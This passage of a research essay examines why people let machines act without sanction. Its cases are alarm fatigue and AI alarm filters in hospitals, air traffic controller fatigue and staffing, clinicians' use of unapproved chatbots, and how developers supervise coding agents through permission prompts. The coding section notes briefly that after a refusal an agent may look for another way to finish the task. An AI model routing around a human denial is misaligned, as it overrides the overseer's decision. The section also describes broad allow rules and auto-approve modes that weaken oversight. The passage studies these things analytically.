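Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from 12,546 to 1,424 a day. Noise dropped from 90 to 72 decibels, and the share of nursing staff who found it acceptable rose from zero to 64 percent. America's Essential Hospitals says no incident reports involved cardiac alarms after the change, but it gives no earlier number for comparison. The hospital changed several things at once in a single unit, and the reported results don't include how fast nurses answered the remaining alarms.

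Nurses in the unit also reported feeling less fatigued at the end of their shifts. If their reports are accurate, harmless alarms in a hospital help to tire the people who have to judge them.

Later programmes have had mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from intensive care. In one, adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15 percent cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43 percent. In another, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency, and note that studies rarely measured what happened to patients. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm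 limits more often than a control group and responded faster than they had before using it.

### AI filters

Software can now sort some false alarms from real ones. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, studied small heart monitors that sit under the skin and send recordings to a clinic. One Medtronic model uses neural networks to remove false alerts before a clinician sees them. In validation tests on two kinds of heart rhythm problem, the filter removed 88.2 and 97.4 percent of false alerts and kept 99.2 and 100 percent of true ones.

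Among 19,320 patients at 140 American clinics, the filtered monitors produced 58.5 percent fewer nonactionable alerts than other models. Katapadi and colleagues compared patients who happened to have different devices, so differences between the patients or the hardware may explain some of the gap. Two authors worked for Medtronic, which also paid the journal's open-access fee.

A before-and-after comparison can easily overstate the effect of a filter. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026), the number of alerts that clinicians reviewed for 445 patients fell by 1,752, from 4,261 to 2,509, after the AI was switched on. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts. The rest of the drop, 745 alerts or more than two-fifths, can't be attributed to the filter because it came from fewer alerts arising in the second period.

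Filters for intensive care are less advanced. In a simulation reported in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026), a neural network reduced the false alarm rate by 38.4 percent with a sensitivity of 84.6 percent. With that performance, the monitor in the worked example would sound about 61 false alarms and 4 real ones, so more than 90 percent of its alarms would still be false. It would also miss nearly one real event in six. The simulation did not model how clinicians would respond. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) describe review evidence that intelligent filtering cuts false alarms and response times, but they consider its effects on safety uncertain.

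Some experimental filters for medication alerts learn from how each prescriber has responded to past alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that this has proved feasible at single sites. But if a doctor has been dismissing important alerts unread, a filter trained on those dismissals could learn to hide them.

### Ignoring a warning and granting authority

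Evidence from hospitals has limited bearing on unsanctioned delegation because ignoring an alarm gives the monitor no new power. The nurse has neglected a warning, but the monitor still can't treat the patient. A developer who approves a coding agent's permission prompt without reading it has authorised the agent to act. Like alarms, these prompts are frequent and mostly harmless, but a developer can't simply ignore one as a nurse can.

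This difference affects how the findings of Ancker and colleagues apply to permission prompts. The clinicians they studied accepted fewer recommendations as alerts multiplied, which, applied literally to prompts, would predict more refusals. More plausibly, people examine each request less and choose whichever option gets them back to work. Ancker's records can't test this, because they show only which option clinicians chose, not whether they read the alert first.

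The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require hospitals to specify who may change alarm limits and who may set them to "off". *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, found that staff sometimes disable alarms to escape the burden they create. Doing so without permission is a violation, but it reduces the machine's role in the patient's care.

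An AI alarm filter is closer to delegation. When Medtronic's software removes an alert, it makes a decision that a technician or clinician used to make, and the clinician never sees the alert. A monitor from Biotronik labels suspect alerts but leaves them in view, so a person can still disagree. A clinic that adopts either product has sanctioned its use, but the delegation is unsanctioned if staff let the software dismiss alerts that the clinic's policy requires a person to review.

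## Short staffing as the cause: air traffic control

The Predator squadron at Nellis had little more than half the crews the Air Force required, which may have caused its exhaustion. An employer with too few people still has to fill every shift, so it asks people to work extra days, come back after short breaks or cover two jobs at once. Those decisions tire operators, and they can also make a procedure impossible to follow, even for an alert operator.

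Short staffing could cause both tiredness and rule-breaking, so the two could occur together without one causing the other. Suppose a control tower needs fourteen controllers and has ten. They work six days a week, and at night one of them often covers two positions, although the rules call for two people. A researcher who compared them with controllers at a fully staffed tower would find them both more tired and more often in breach of the rules. Rest would not stop this breach, because the tower would still lack a second person for the night shift. The shortage might also cause harm through tiredness, if long hours led controllers to check less. In that case, rest would help even while the tower remained short-staffed.

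American air traffic control is a good case for studying short staffing as a cause of fatigue, because scientists have measured controllers' sleep and alertness, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs the controllers, publishes staffing and overtime figures.

### The compressed week

Many controllers who work nights follow a schedule called the 2-2-1, or "rattler". It has two afternoon shifts, then two early morning shifts, then a midnight shift, so the start times move backwards around the clock. Controllers work the five shifts within four days and then have 80 hours off.

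On the fourth day, the hardest, a controller might finish a morning shift at 2 p.m. and start the midnight shift at 10 p.m. That leaves eight hours to commute both ways, eat and sleep, and the sleep has to come in the afternoon or evening, when the body clock favours being awake. The controller, who got up before dawn that day, then works through the hours when the body clock most favours sleep.

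NASA researchers Orasanu, Parke and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Schedule Changes for Air Traffic Service (ATS) Providers*, surveyed 3,268 air traffic staff in 2010 and followed 211 controllers at 30 facilities for two weeks. The controllers wore wrist monitors that recorded their sleep, and they took a five-minute reaction test three times per shift. They slept an average of 6.9 hours before an afternoon shift, 5.4 before an early morning shift and 3.25 before a midnight shift. The study was complete in December 2012 but did not appear online until August 2015, according to Connecticut Public's *FAA Study* (2015).

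The schedule was still common a decade later. A panel of three sleep scientists analysed FAA shift records for the agency's *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024) and found that in January 2024, 69 percent of midnight shifts began on the same day the controller had finished a day shift.

Short staffing is only part of the reason facilities still use the rattler. Managers at each of the FAA's 313 facilities negotiate schedules with union representatives, and many people believe controllers like the long break. The union has also defended the schedule on safety grounds. According to PBS, the union said NASA's research showed that the rattler produced fewer periods of fatigue risk overall, as long as controllers had proper rest periods.

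The FAA's panel doubted that the schedule was so popular. It pointed to a survey of more than 4,000 controllers, published in 2001, in which the most common complaint among those on the rattler was the quick turnarounds. Controllers most often said they would prefer weeks or months on the same shift. Some earlier FAA studies had found the rattler no worse than the alternatives, or even better, but the panel objected that those alternatives, which included five night shifts in a row, were tiring too. The panel urged the FAA to eliminate the rattler.

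### Slower but still accurate

The controllers Orasanu and colleagues tested reacted most slowly and had the most lapses on midnight shifts. Their reactions also slowed during a shift, and over the working week as they slept less. In the survey, 61 percent of respondents said they had caught themselves about to doze off while working in the past year, as did 70 percent of those who regularly worked midnight shifts. Fewer than one in five certified controllers took part, and tired ones may have been more willing to respond.

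A smaller European study, *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026), examined how fatigue affects different parts of performance. Seventeen controllers took a three-minute test before, during and after their shifts, pressing a button each time a signal appeared, which was every three seconds. By the end of a shift, they reacted more slowly and had more lapses, defined as reactions longer than half a second. But they seldom missed a signal altogether, and they missed fewer than a laboratory group of young adults who had been awake for 20 hours.

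The controllers' reactions were slower than the laboratory group's even before the shift began. Drogoul and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting fatigue from accumulated lost sleep. Age may explain some of the difference, since the controllers averaged 42 years old and the laboratory group 23. The researchers also did not monitor how much the controllers had slept.

Like the Predator crews, the controllers gave up speed to protect accuracy. However, the test only required them to press the button. Controllers at work also have lesser tasks that could slip unnoticed, such as rechecking an aircraft that seems to be where it should be. The test had no such task, so it can't show whether tired controllers check less.

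### Too few people, or poor schedules

According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency had 10,693 certified controllers in September 2025, which was 1,870 (15 percent) short of its target of 12,563. Overtime has risen substantially as the FAA has tried to cover the gap.

| Financial year | Overtime rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.7% | $53 million |
| 2019 | 4.5% | $140 million |
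| 2022 | 6.6% | $204 million |
| 2025 | 7.3% | $259 million |

The FAA says that recent overtime levels "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime" and that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout. *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 400 people who identified themselves as controllers warned that the system was at breaking point. They are not a random sample, because they volunteered their warnings, but they and the FAA largely agree about overtime.

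The size of the shortage depends on the staffing target. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026) put the shortage at about 3,500 controllers in April. The FAA then lowered its allowance for the time controllers spend on leave, in training and on other duties from 2.14 to 1.87, following a review of its staffing models in the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). If the target moves in proportion, the old allowance would have required about 14,400 controllers for the same traffic, so the revision removed roughly half the shortage without adding any controllers. Flying reports that the controllers' union, which had no part in the plan, disputes the new model.

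The best evidence that short staffing affects safety as well as comfort comes from six-day weeks, which usually mean overtime. Only about 4 percent of the people Orasanu and colleagues surveyed regularly worked six-day weeks, but about 14 percent had worked one in their last full week. Of those on a six-day schedule, 32 percent reported an operational event, such as an error in handling traffic, in the previous year, compared with 17 percent of the others. A sixth shift adds only a fifth to working time, which can't account for a near doubling.

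The type of facility might explain more of it. Over 30 percent of respondents at approach control facilities, which guide aircraft into and out of airports, had worked six days in their last full week, compared with 11 or 12 percent at towers and at the centres that handle cruising aircraft. If approach control is also harder work, its controllers would report more events whatever their schedule.

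Orasanu and colleagues also tested the staffing explanation more directly. They compared each facility's staffing with the FAA's target and found no effect on controllers' sleep or alertness. Approach controllers, the group with the most six-day weeks, slept longer on average than the others. When controllers rated their workload higher, they reacted faster and had fewer lapses, which suggests that a quiet night is harder on alertness than heavy traffic.

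These results are evidence against a simple causal link between short staffing at a facility and sleepy controllers, but they don't rule one out. Thirty facilities is a small sample, and a yearly staffing figure can miss a night when two people called in sick. The overtime rate was also only about 2 percent in 2010, less than a third of its 2025 level, so the study could not observe the shortage that controllers now complain of.

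Poor scheduling may matter as much as the number of controllers. According to the FAA, local managers still draw up schedules by hand, and controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. The agency calculates that it could meet its staffing target with its current controllers if they spent five hours directing traffic. The FAA's panel also judged that many of its 58 proposals needed no extra controllers.

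The extra hour would have to come from the rest of the shift. FAA figures show that controllers spend about 1.2 hours a shift on other duties and 2.3 hours available but not directing traffic, apart from an hour for lunch and breaks. Some of that time is probably wasted. On a night shift, however, controllers may use some of it to recover, and a schedule that filled it with work would reduce overtime but increase time-on-task fatigue.

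The fault may lie in the headcount or the schedule, but individual controllers have little control over either, since both are set by the employer and the union. This is the most persuasive part of the case for treating fatigue as a symptom. A bad schedule could still lead to a missed check by causing fatigue.

### Rest rules

The FAA already had rules on rest, and most schedules complied with them. In the first ten weeks of 2024, the panel found 562 morning shifts that followed less than the required nine hours off, about 1 percent of the total. It also found 148 midnight shifts that followed a same-day shift with less than eight hours off. The records don't show who arranged these shifts or why, and the panel thought administrative duties, which have different limits, might explain some of the apparent breaches.

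Much of the worst scheduling was legal. One controller worked all 70 days of the period, 69 of them on night shifts, and the panel noted that the policy allowed it. Like the Reaper crews who flew under waivers, this controller could have been dangerously tired without anyone breaking a rule.

In April, an FAA directive (2024) required at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days. The FAA and the union then agreed that the following year's schedules would include 10 hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments.

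The NASA data support the ten-hour minimum. Orasanu and colleagues found that controllers slept no longer before an early shift when they had nine hours off than when they had eight, but slept significantly longer when they had ten or more. The gain appeared only before the morning shift on the fourth day of the week, when controllers had already lost sleep.

The twelve-hour rule should change schedules more. A controller who finishes a morning shift at 2 p.m. could not start again until 2 a.m. To start a midnight shift at 10 p.m., they would have to finish the morning shift by 10 a.m., so an eight-hour shift would have to start at 2 a.m. The usual rattler therefore can't meet the rule. A facility can move the midnight shift to another day or give it to someone else, and both are easier with more people.

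### Two controllers at LaGuardia

Even a well-rested controller may be working with too few colleagues. At about 11:37 p.m. on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport struck a fire truck, and both pilots died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that two controllers were in the tower. According to Good Morning America, the ground controller, who was also in charge of the shift, was dealing with a plane that had abandoned two take-offs and declared an emergency. The other controller, who handled the runway, also took over the ground radio frequency.

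That arrangement may have broken the tower's own procedure. In a report carried by Claims Journal (2026), Reuters described a document suggesting that controllers should not have combined roles before midnight. Controllers elsewhere told Reuters that shortages were making combined roles more common. The FAA's panel had already listed combined positions as a sign of short staffing, along with overtime and supervisors who direct traffic themselves.

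The evidence for a shortage at LaGuardia is mixed. The shift had its standard two controllers. In September 2025 the tower had 32 certified controllers against a target of 37, about the same proportion as the country as a whole. Seven more had transferred in and were still training. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that two-person night shifts had long concerned the board, according to Newsday. She described a heavy workload and cautioned against blaming the controllers. Flight delays had also made the tower busier than expected.

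There is little evidence that the controllers were exhausted. Both were early in their shift, so they probably weren't tired from hours of continuous work, though they could have slept too little the night before. The preliminary report gives no probable cause.

The accident is also not a known case of unsanctioned delegation. The controllers combined positions, which gave one person more work but did not give any machine more authority. The tower had an automated system that warns of possible runway collisions, but it gave no warning. KEYT reports that the system could not track the fire trucks reliably because they carried no transponders. The published findings don't show that either controller took the lack of a warning to mean that the runway was clear, though one of them might have.

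According to the panel, the rules let one controller on a midnight shift take over every position after the first 90 minutes or at 1:30 a.m., whichever is later. Controllers often use this to give each other long rest breaks. If one of them calls in sick, the other may get no break and, with nobody to take over, has no way to declare themselves unfit for duty. The panel also warned that controllers who report fatigue could face punishment in some circumstances. A tired controller working alone keeps working because the FAA has provided no practical alternative, and sleepiness alone would not adequately explain what they did next.

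### AI tools and their authority

Controllers could delegate too much to AI only if they had a tool that could exercise their authority. The AI in the FAA's 2026 plan is for managing traffic in advance. Well before the day of departure, machine learning models would simulate how the national airspace will perform and help balance demand where airspace is crowded. The FAA also promises software to build work schedules, electronic versions of the strips that record each flight's details, and text messages between controllers and pilots. The plan describes no AI tool that would give instructions to aircraft.

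It is uncertain when controllers will get the new systems. *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a September report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had not produced a reliable cost estimate or an integrated schedule for the modernisation.

The research on controller fatigue documents no case of a controller giving an AI system more authority than the rules allowed. The researchers were measuring sleep, alertness and working hours, so they were unlikely to find one. Like the Predator pilots, controllers may also have had little work they could hand over to an AI system. The panel expected the risk to grow. It warned that new technology meant to reduce workload could make controllers complacent about monitoring it, and that fatigue would affect how complacent they became.

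Short staffing could then lead to delegation in two ways. The FAA might approve a tool that spots conflicts between aircraft and let one controller cover two positions with its help. This would be sanctioned delegation, decided by managers who may never work a night shift. A controller covering both positions alone might also lack the time to check the tool's advice and accept it without a check the rules required. This would be unsanctioned delegation, and it could happen even if the controller had slept for eight hours.

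## Workload and missing tools as the cause: clinicians using unapproved AI

A hospital doctor can hand work to an AI system far more easily than an air traffic controller can, because she has ChatGPT on her phone. If her hospital hasn't approved it for clinical use, asking it for a diagnosis and acting on the answer is unsanctioned delegation, however carefully she reads the answer. Shadow AI in health care is therefore the clearest case of people breaking policy to use AI at work, and researchers have asked some of the users why they do it.

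### What Swedish physicians wrote

The fullest answers come from *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, a study published in July 2026 by Petersson, Irgang and colleagues. They analysed free-text survey responses collected from 357 physicians in Sweden between December 2023 and January 2024. A polling company recruited the physicians from its panel of health professionals, and only those who already used AI at work could take part.

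The researchers asked physicians about AI in general, including what had influenced their decisions to use it. Although they hadn't set out to study unapproved tools, they noticed while coding the answers that many described tools no hospital had bought or certified, mostly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. They then restarted the coding.

Researchers found that physicians used chatbots in four ways. In clinical work, physicians asked for a second opinion as they would from a colleague, especially on rare conditions and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's de-identified history and test results and received a list of possible diagnoses. In administrative work, another used a chatbot to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Physicians also used chatbots for research and professional development, mainly to keep up with their field.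 The fourth kind of use came from curiosity about the technology, and several physicians had programmed their own tools.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass a conformity assessment, which general-purpose chatbots have not done. Petersson and colleagues therefore treat clinical use as the most serious breach. They say that whether much of the other use is allowed depends on the employer's policy, which they couldn't check because the answers were anonymous.

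Sometimes the employer introduces the unapproved tool. In a survey by the security company Imprivata, nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations said they did this at least sometimes (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*). A nurse who uses such a tool may reasonably assume it is allowed.

The Swedish physicians said they used unapproved AI to reduce their workload, make up for gaps in their hospitals' systems, and find knowledge that was hard to get through the usual channels. Petersson and colleagues conclude that shadow AI mainly makes up for a lack of approved tools. Their evidence for putting that reason first is weak, because they did not count how often physicians gave each reason. The survey also had no question about sleep or exhaustion. The answers date from about a year after ChatGPT's release, when curiosity about it was probably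 near its height.

### Too much work, poor tools or curiosity

For Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, published in January 2026, a research firm surveyed 256 healthcare providers and 262 administrators in the United States in December 2025. Forty percent of respondents had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work without using it, and a further 17 percent had used one. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 19 percent of administrators had used one, compared with 15 percent of doctors.

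Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a clinical reference tool with an AI version, and its report ends by promoting it. The company therefore benefits if hospitals conclude that their staff lack good approved tools.

Wolters Kluwer's *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare* breaks down the reasons given by those who had used an unauthorised tool.

| Reason | Providers | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
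| Faster workflow | 45% | 51% |
| Better functionality, or no approved tool | 27% | 39% |
| Curiosity or experimentation | 26% | 10% |

The percentages for providers are based on very few people. Fifteen percent of 256 is about 38, so roughly 17 providers chose a faster workflow and ten chose curiosity.

The second row combines people who had no approved tool with people who had one and preferred something else. Wolters Kluwer says elsewhere that 24 percent of these providers chose better functionality than the approved tools offered, which suggests that few lacked an approved tool. For most of this group, a hospital would need to supply a better tool than those it has already approved.

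"Faster workflow" is even less specific. A doctor might choose it because she is overworked, with forty patients and no time to write their letters, because she has a normal workload and wants to get home for dinner, or because the approved software is poor and takes ten minutes to do what ChatGPT does in one.

Even the overworked doctor may be well rested and still have more work than she can finish, like a controller in a short-staffed tower. Her answer therefore doesn't show that fatigue was the cause.

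Time-stamped records of chatbot use could help separate the motives. If tiredness were the cause, a doctor would use the chatbot more at the end of a shift than at the beginning, even for similar tasks and equally long patient lists. If overwork were the cause, her use would rise with the number of patients, including in the first hour. If curiosity were the cause, she should use a new tool heavily when it first appears, and use chatbots often on quiet days. Each person answered the Swedish and American surveys only once, so the results can't show these patterns.

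The American survey's results give little support to fatigue as a cause. Administrators were slightly more likely than clinicians to give speed as their reason, though they presumably work fewer nights. Junior doctors often do much of the night work, but 14 percent of providers with less than five years' experience had used an unapproved tool, about the same as for providers overall.

The published results include no measure of burnout, but press coverage has linked them to it, as in BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's chief technology officer also named burnout and staff shortages as reasons for a surge in shadow AI during 2025. According to the company's own report, however, burnout had been easing but was still too high.

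Readers could make the same mistake with a British survey. Robinson (2026), in *Survey*, reports that nine in ten National Health Service staff use AI and that 75 percent regularly feel overstretched. At least 65 percent of staff must therefore fall into both groups, even if feeling overstretched has no effect on AI use.

### Measured burnout, hours and night shifts

Two studies in 2026 measured burnout and AI use in the same people. The one closer to shadow AI, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university. It found that 44 percent used generative AI at least weekly to write clinical documents, and 89 percent of those users relied on ChatGPT. The survey did not distinguish approved from unapproved use. Only about one in five respondents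 knew of any hospital guidance on it, so many may not have known of any rule against it.

Regular chatbot users scored slightly lower for emotional exhaustion than their colleagues, averaging 21.7 on a 54-point scale compared with 24.4. They would be expected to score higher if exhaustion drove people to chatbots. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with users scoring anywhere from 5.6 points lower to 0.3 points higher. Users also worked slightly longer weeks, at 49.5 hours compared with 47.9, but this difference was not significant either.

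The only sign of a heavier workload was that users spent about 128 minutes a day on documentation, 12 more than non-users, a barely statistically significant difference. The groups differed much more clearly in their attitudes. Each ten-point increase in trust in the AI's accuracy, on a 100-point scale, was associated with 2.4 times the odds of regular use, after adjustment for age, profession and other attitudes. People who found the tools more useful, or worried less about confidentiality, were also more likely to use them.

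A single survey can't show whether exhaustion and trust came before AI use or after it, though. Users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, so exhausted staff may have taken up ChatGPT, felt better because of it, and been no more tired than anyone else by the time of the survey. Trust, too, may have grown through use. The survey also measured exhaustion with a burnout scale, which doesn't measure sleepiness.

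In the Romanian study by Stoiacovici and colleagues, clinicians also said they read an average of 70 percent of the AI's drafts line by line before adding them to the record, although 64 percent of users had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient. Users who trusted the AI more checked less, and those who had seen an error checked more. A clinician who signed a draft without reading it would be approving it in name only. The study did not compare checking with exhaustion, which would have been a more direct test of whether tired clinicians delegate more.

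The larger study, *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 961 Chinese physicians between September and November 2025. Physicians with the most night work were no more likely than the others to use generative AI. Of those who worked at least three night shifts a week, 25 percent never used it, compared with 13 percent of those who worked one or two and 23 percent of those who worked none. Burnout was about as common among the most frequent users (60 percent) as among those who never used AI (65 percent).

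However, among physicians with three or more night shifts a week, those who used AI had 14 times the odds of burnout. The plausible range is wide, from 2.4 to 81, the comparison group contained only 28 people, and Guo and colleagues examined many subgroups. Even if the association is real, AI may be adding to the burnout. One physician they interviewed said that constantly checking the AI's output might add to the mental workload, and another said that faster systems had only raised expectations of how much doctors would produce.

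Guo and colleagues did not distinguish approved tools from unapproved ones. Neither study gives good evidence that exhaustion leads clinicians to use unapproved AI, but neither followed people from shift to shift, so both could have missed a short-lived effect of tiredness.

### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

If clinicians use unapproved AI because they lack approved tools, supplying an approved tool should reduce that use. A good test would give the tool to some departments but not others and compare how much each group uses unapproved tools. The available figures come from weaker comparisons.

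The most encouraging figures are in Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026* (2026), which draws on usage records from some of the security company's healthcare customers. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of AI users who relied on personal accounts fell from 82 to 32 percent, while the share who relied on accounts managed by their organisation rose from 12 to 56 percent. Another 10 percent switched between the two, up from 5 percent. Including them, 43 percent still used a personal account, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

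The share of people using personal accounts may have fallen because they switched to approved tools, or because the number of people using AI was growing. If that number doubled over the year, about as many people would have been using personal accounts at the end as at the start, and the share would have fallen because newcomers began with the approved tool. Organisations were also blocking some AI applications, which alone could have reduced personal use. Netskope would probably have stopped recording a doctor's AI use if she moved from a hospital computer to her own phone and connection.

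A smaller poll is consistent with this. *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that front-line staff at organisations with mature AI governance were 30 percent less likely to use shadow AI every week. The poll covered only 136 front-line workers, and mature governance can mean clear rules and training as well as better tools, so better tools may not explain the whole difference.

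Poor tools may have mixed effects on the use of unapproved ones. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 full-time employees, not specifically in health care, for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*. Where company AI was inadequate, employees were more frustrated with it but also less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI. These two emotions had different effects on unapproved use, so the overall effect of improving a tool is hard to predict.

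Doctors who choose their own AI tools seem to care about quality. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports a survey of hospital doctors at one institution, which had neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool. Two-thirds of them used AI in their clinical work. Of the 36 users, 28 used OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, and only four used ChatGPT. A hospital that offered these doctors a general chatbot might not persuade many of them to switch.

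Staff may make little use of an approved chatbot. In December 2023, Boston Children's Hospital launched a secure one that could handle patient information and was open to all of its roughly 15,800 employees. Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, found that 13.6 percent of staff requested access over 14 months, and a third of those never logged in. Only about 7 percent of all employees ever used it.

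The researchers asked people why they had never used the tool or had soon stopped. Of the 142 who replied, 51 percent said they hadn't had time to explore it and 22 percent couldn't work out how to use it. Fewer than 6 percent wanted better answers. Some already had another AI platform, but the study did not measure unapproved use. Only a tenth of those asked replied, and the busiest may have been the least likely to do so. Still, the replies suggest that heavy workloads can keep staff from using an approved tool, and those staff may instead use whichever chatbot they already know.

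*Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a later paper by two of the researchers (Rader and Brownstein, 2026), argues that physicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can evaluate it. Their own hospital's chatbot had the same problem on a small scale, generally offering new models several months after their public release.

Building the tool into software that clinicians already have open may help. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant inside a hospital's record system that attracted 1,028 users in five months, 55 percent of whom used it at least weekly. That is a better result than Boston's, but the figures don't show whether any of those users stopped using ChatGPT.

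Staff can also use an approved tool for unapproved purposes. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* examined 30,503 conversations with a secure chatbot. Most were about emails and other office work, but 5.9 percent involved clinical decisions, which the researchers classed as off-label use. Clinicians started only 2 percent of the conversations, so staff with no clinical role probably started many of those about clinical decisions.

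## Earned trust as the cause: how people use coding agents

At the Romanian hospital, clinicians who regularly used chatbots trusted the AI notably more than their colleagues did, but were about as exhausted. Coding agents allow a better test of trust as an explanation, because the vendor can record how people supervise an agent in their first sessions and hundreds of sessions later.

Suppose a developer has checked an agent's work several hundred times and found little wrong. Each new check interrupts her and seems less likely to catch anything. Version control lets her undo most of what the agent does, and she can test the code before anyone uses it. Letting the agent run and inspecting what it produces may then be the best use of her attention, and she would do the same when well rested. If her employer's policy still requires her to approve every step, she is breaking it, but shorter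 shifts would not change her behaviour.

Trust and tiredness should also follow different patterns over time. If a developer delegates more late in the day because she is tired, she should take some of that work back the next morning. Trust based on experience should grow over weeks and last overnight. Habituation can also last from one day to the next, so it is harder than tiredness to tell apart from trust.

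### How permission prompts work

Before a coding agent's action runs, the program on the developer's computer checks it against her settings. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, while an "allow" rule approves it in advance. If no rule covers the action and the agent is in manual mode, the program usually pauses and shows her the request. She can approve it once, turn off future prompts for that kind of command, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent may look for another way to finish the task.

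Developers can remove permission prompts a few at a time. One setting lets the agent edit files in the project folder without approval but still requires it for most commands. Developers can also write allow rules, which let the agent take specified actions without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so such a rule permits almost anything, even though the developer still appears to be approving actions by hand.

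People have a practical reason to turn on full auto-approve, whether or not they trust the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) points out that users couldn't start a large task and walk away with the original settings, which asked about every file edit and shell command. In recent versions, the prompt for a shell command can also include an option to approve it and switch the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions. A developer who is tired of prompts can use this option to stop most of them.

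### From approving steps to monitoring

The main evidence for earned trust is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 percent of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

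Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong or the agent needs new directions. Anthropic argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

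The timing fits trust better than tiredness as the explanation. Auto-approve use rose gradually over hundreds of sessions, with many nights' sleep in between. Anthropic's August announcement also reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, before the session can have tired anyone. A developer might still choose that mode because she remembers how tiring the prompts were last week, or because she is already exhausted from other work.

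Anthropic's internal results also fit the trust explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have trusted the agent more or had fewer mistakes to correct.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, looked at expertise instead of experience with the tool. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Fifteen percent of novice sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. The people who got the most work out of each instruction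 were therefore well placed to judge the results. They don't look too exhausted to supervise, although experts may also write fuller instructions that give the agent more to do.

In the same study, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts mostly concern the second kind. In Anthropic's August figures, users similarly rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Someone who had stopped paying attention altogether would presumably approve both. But users usually see a plan before the work starts, when they may be fresher, and they often reject one just to ask for changes.

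### How far the usage figures go

Anthropic's February study compared users with different amounts of experience, and those who reached 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. The study covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the earliest of them had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the results. People who use an agent that heavily may have been keener on auto-approve than occasional users in their first week. They may also be more tired, though Anthropic did not measure tiredness.

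At the time, Claude Code started in manual mode, so anyone who preferred auto-approve had to learn about it and turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. Since auto mode became the default for many users in August 2026, a session without routine prompts has been even weaker evidence of trust, because the user may not have chosen that mode. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when people let it work for longer.

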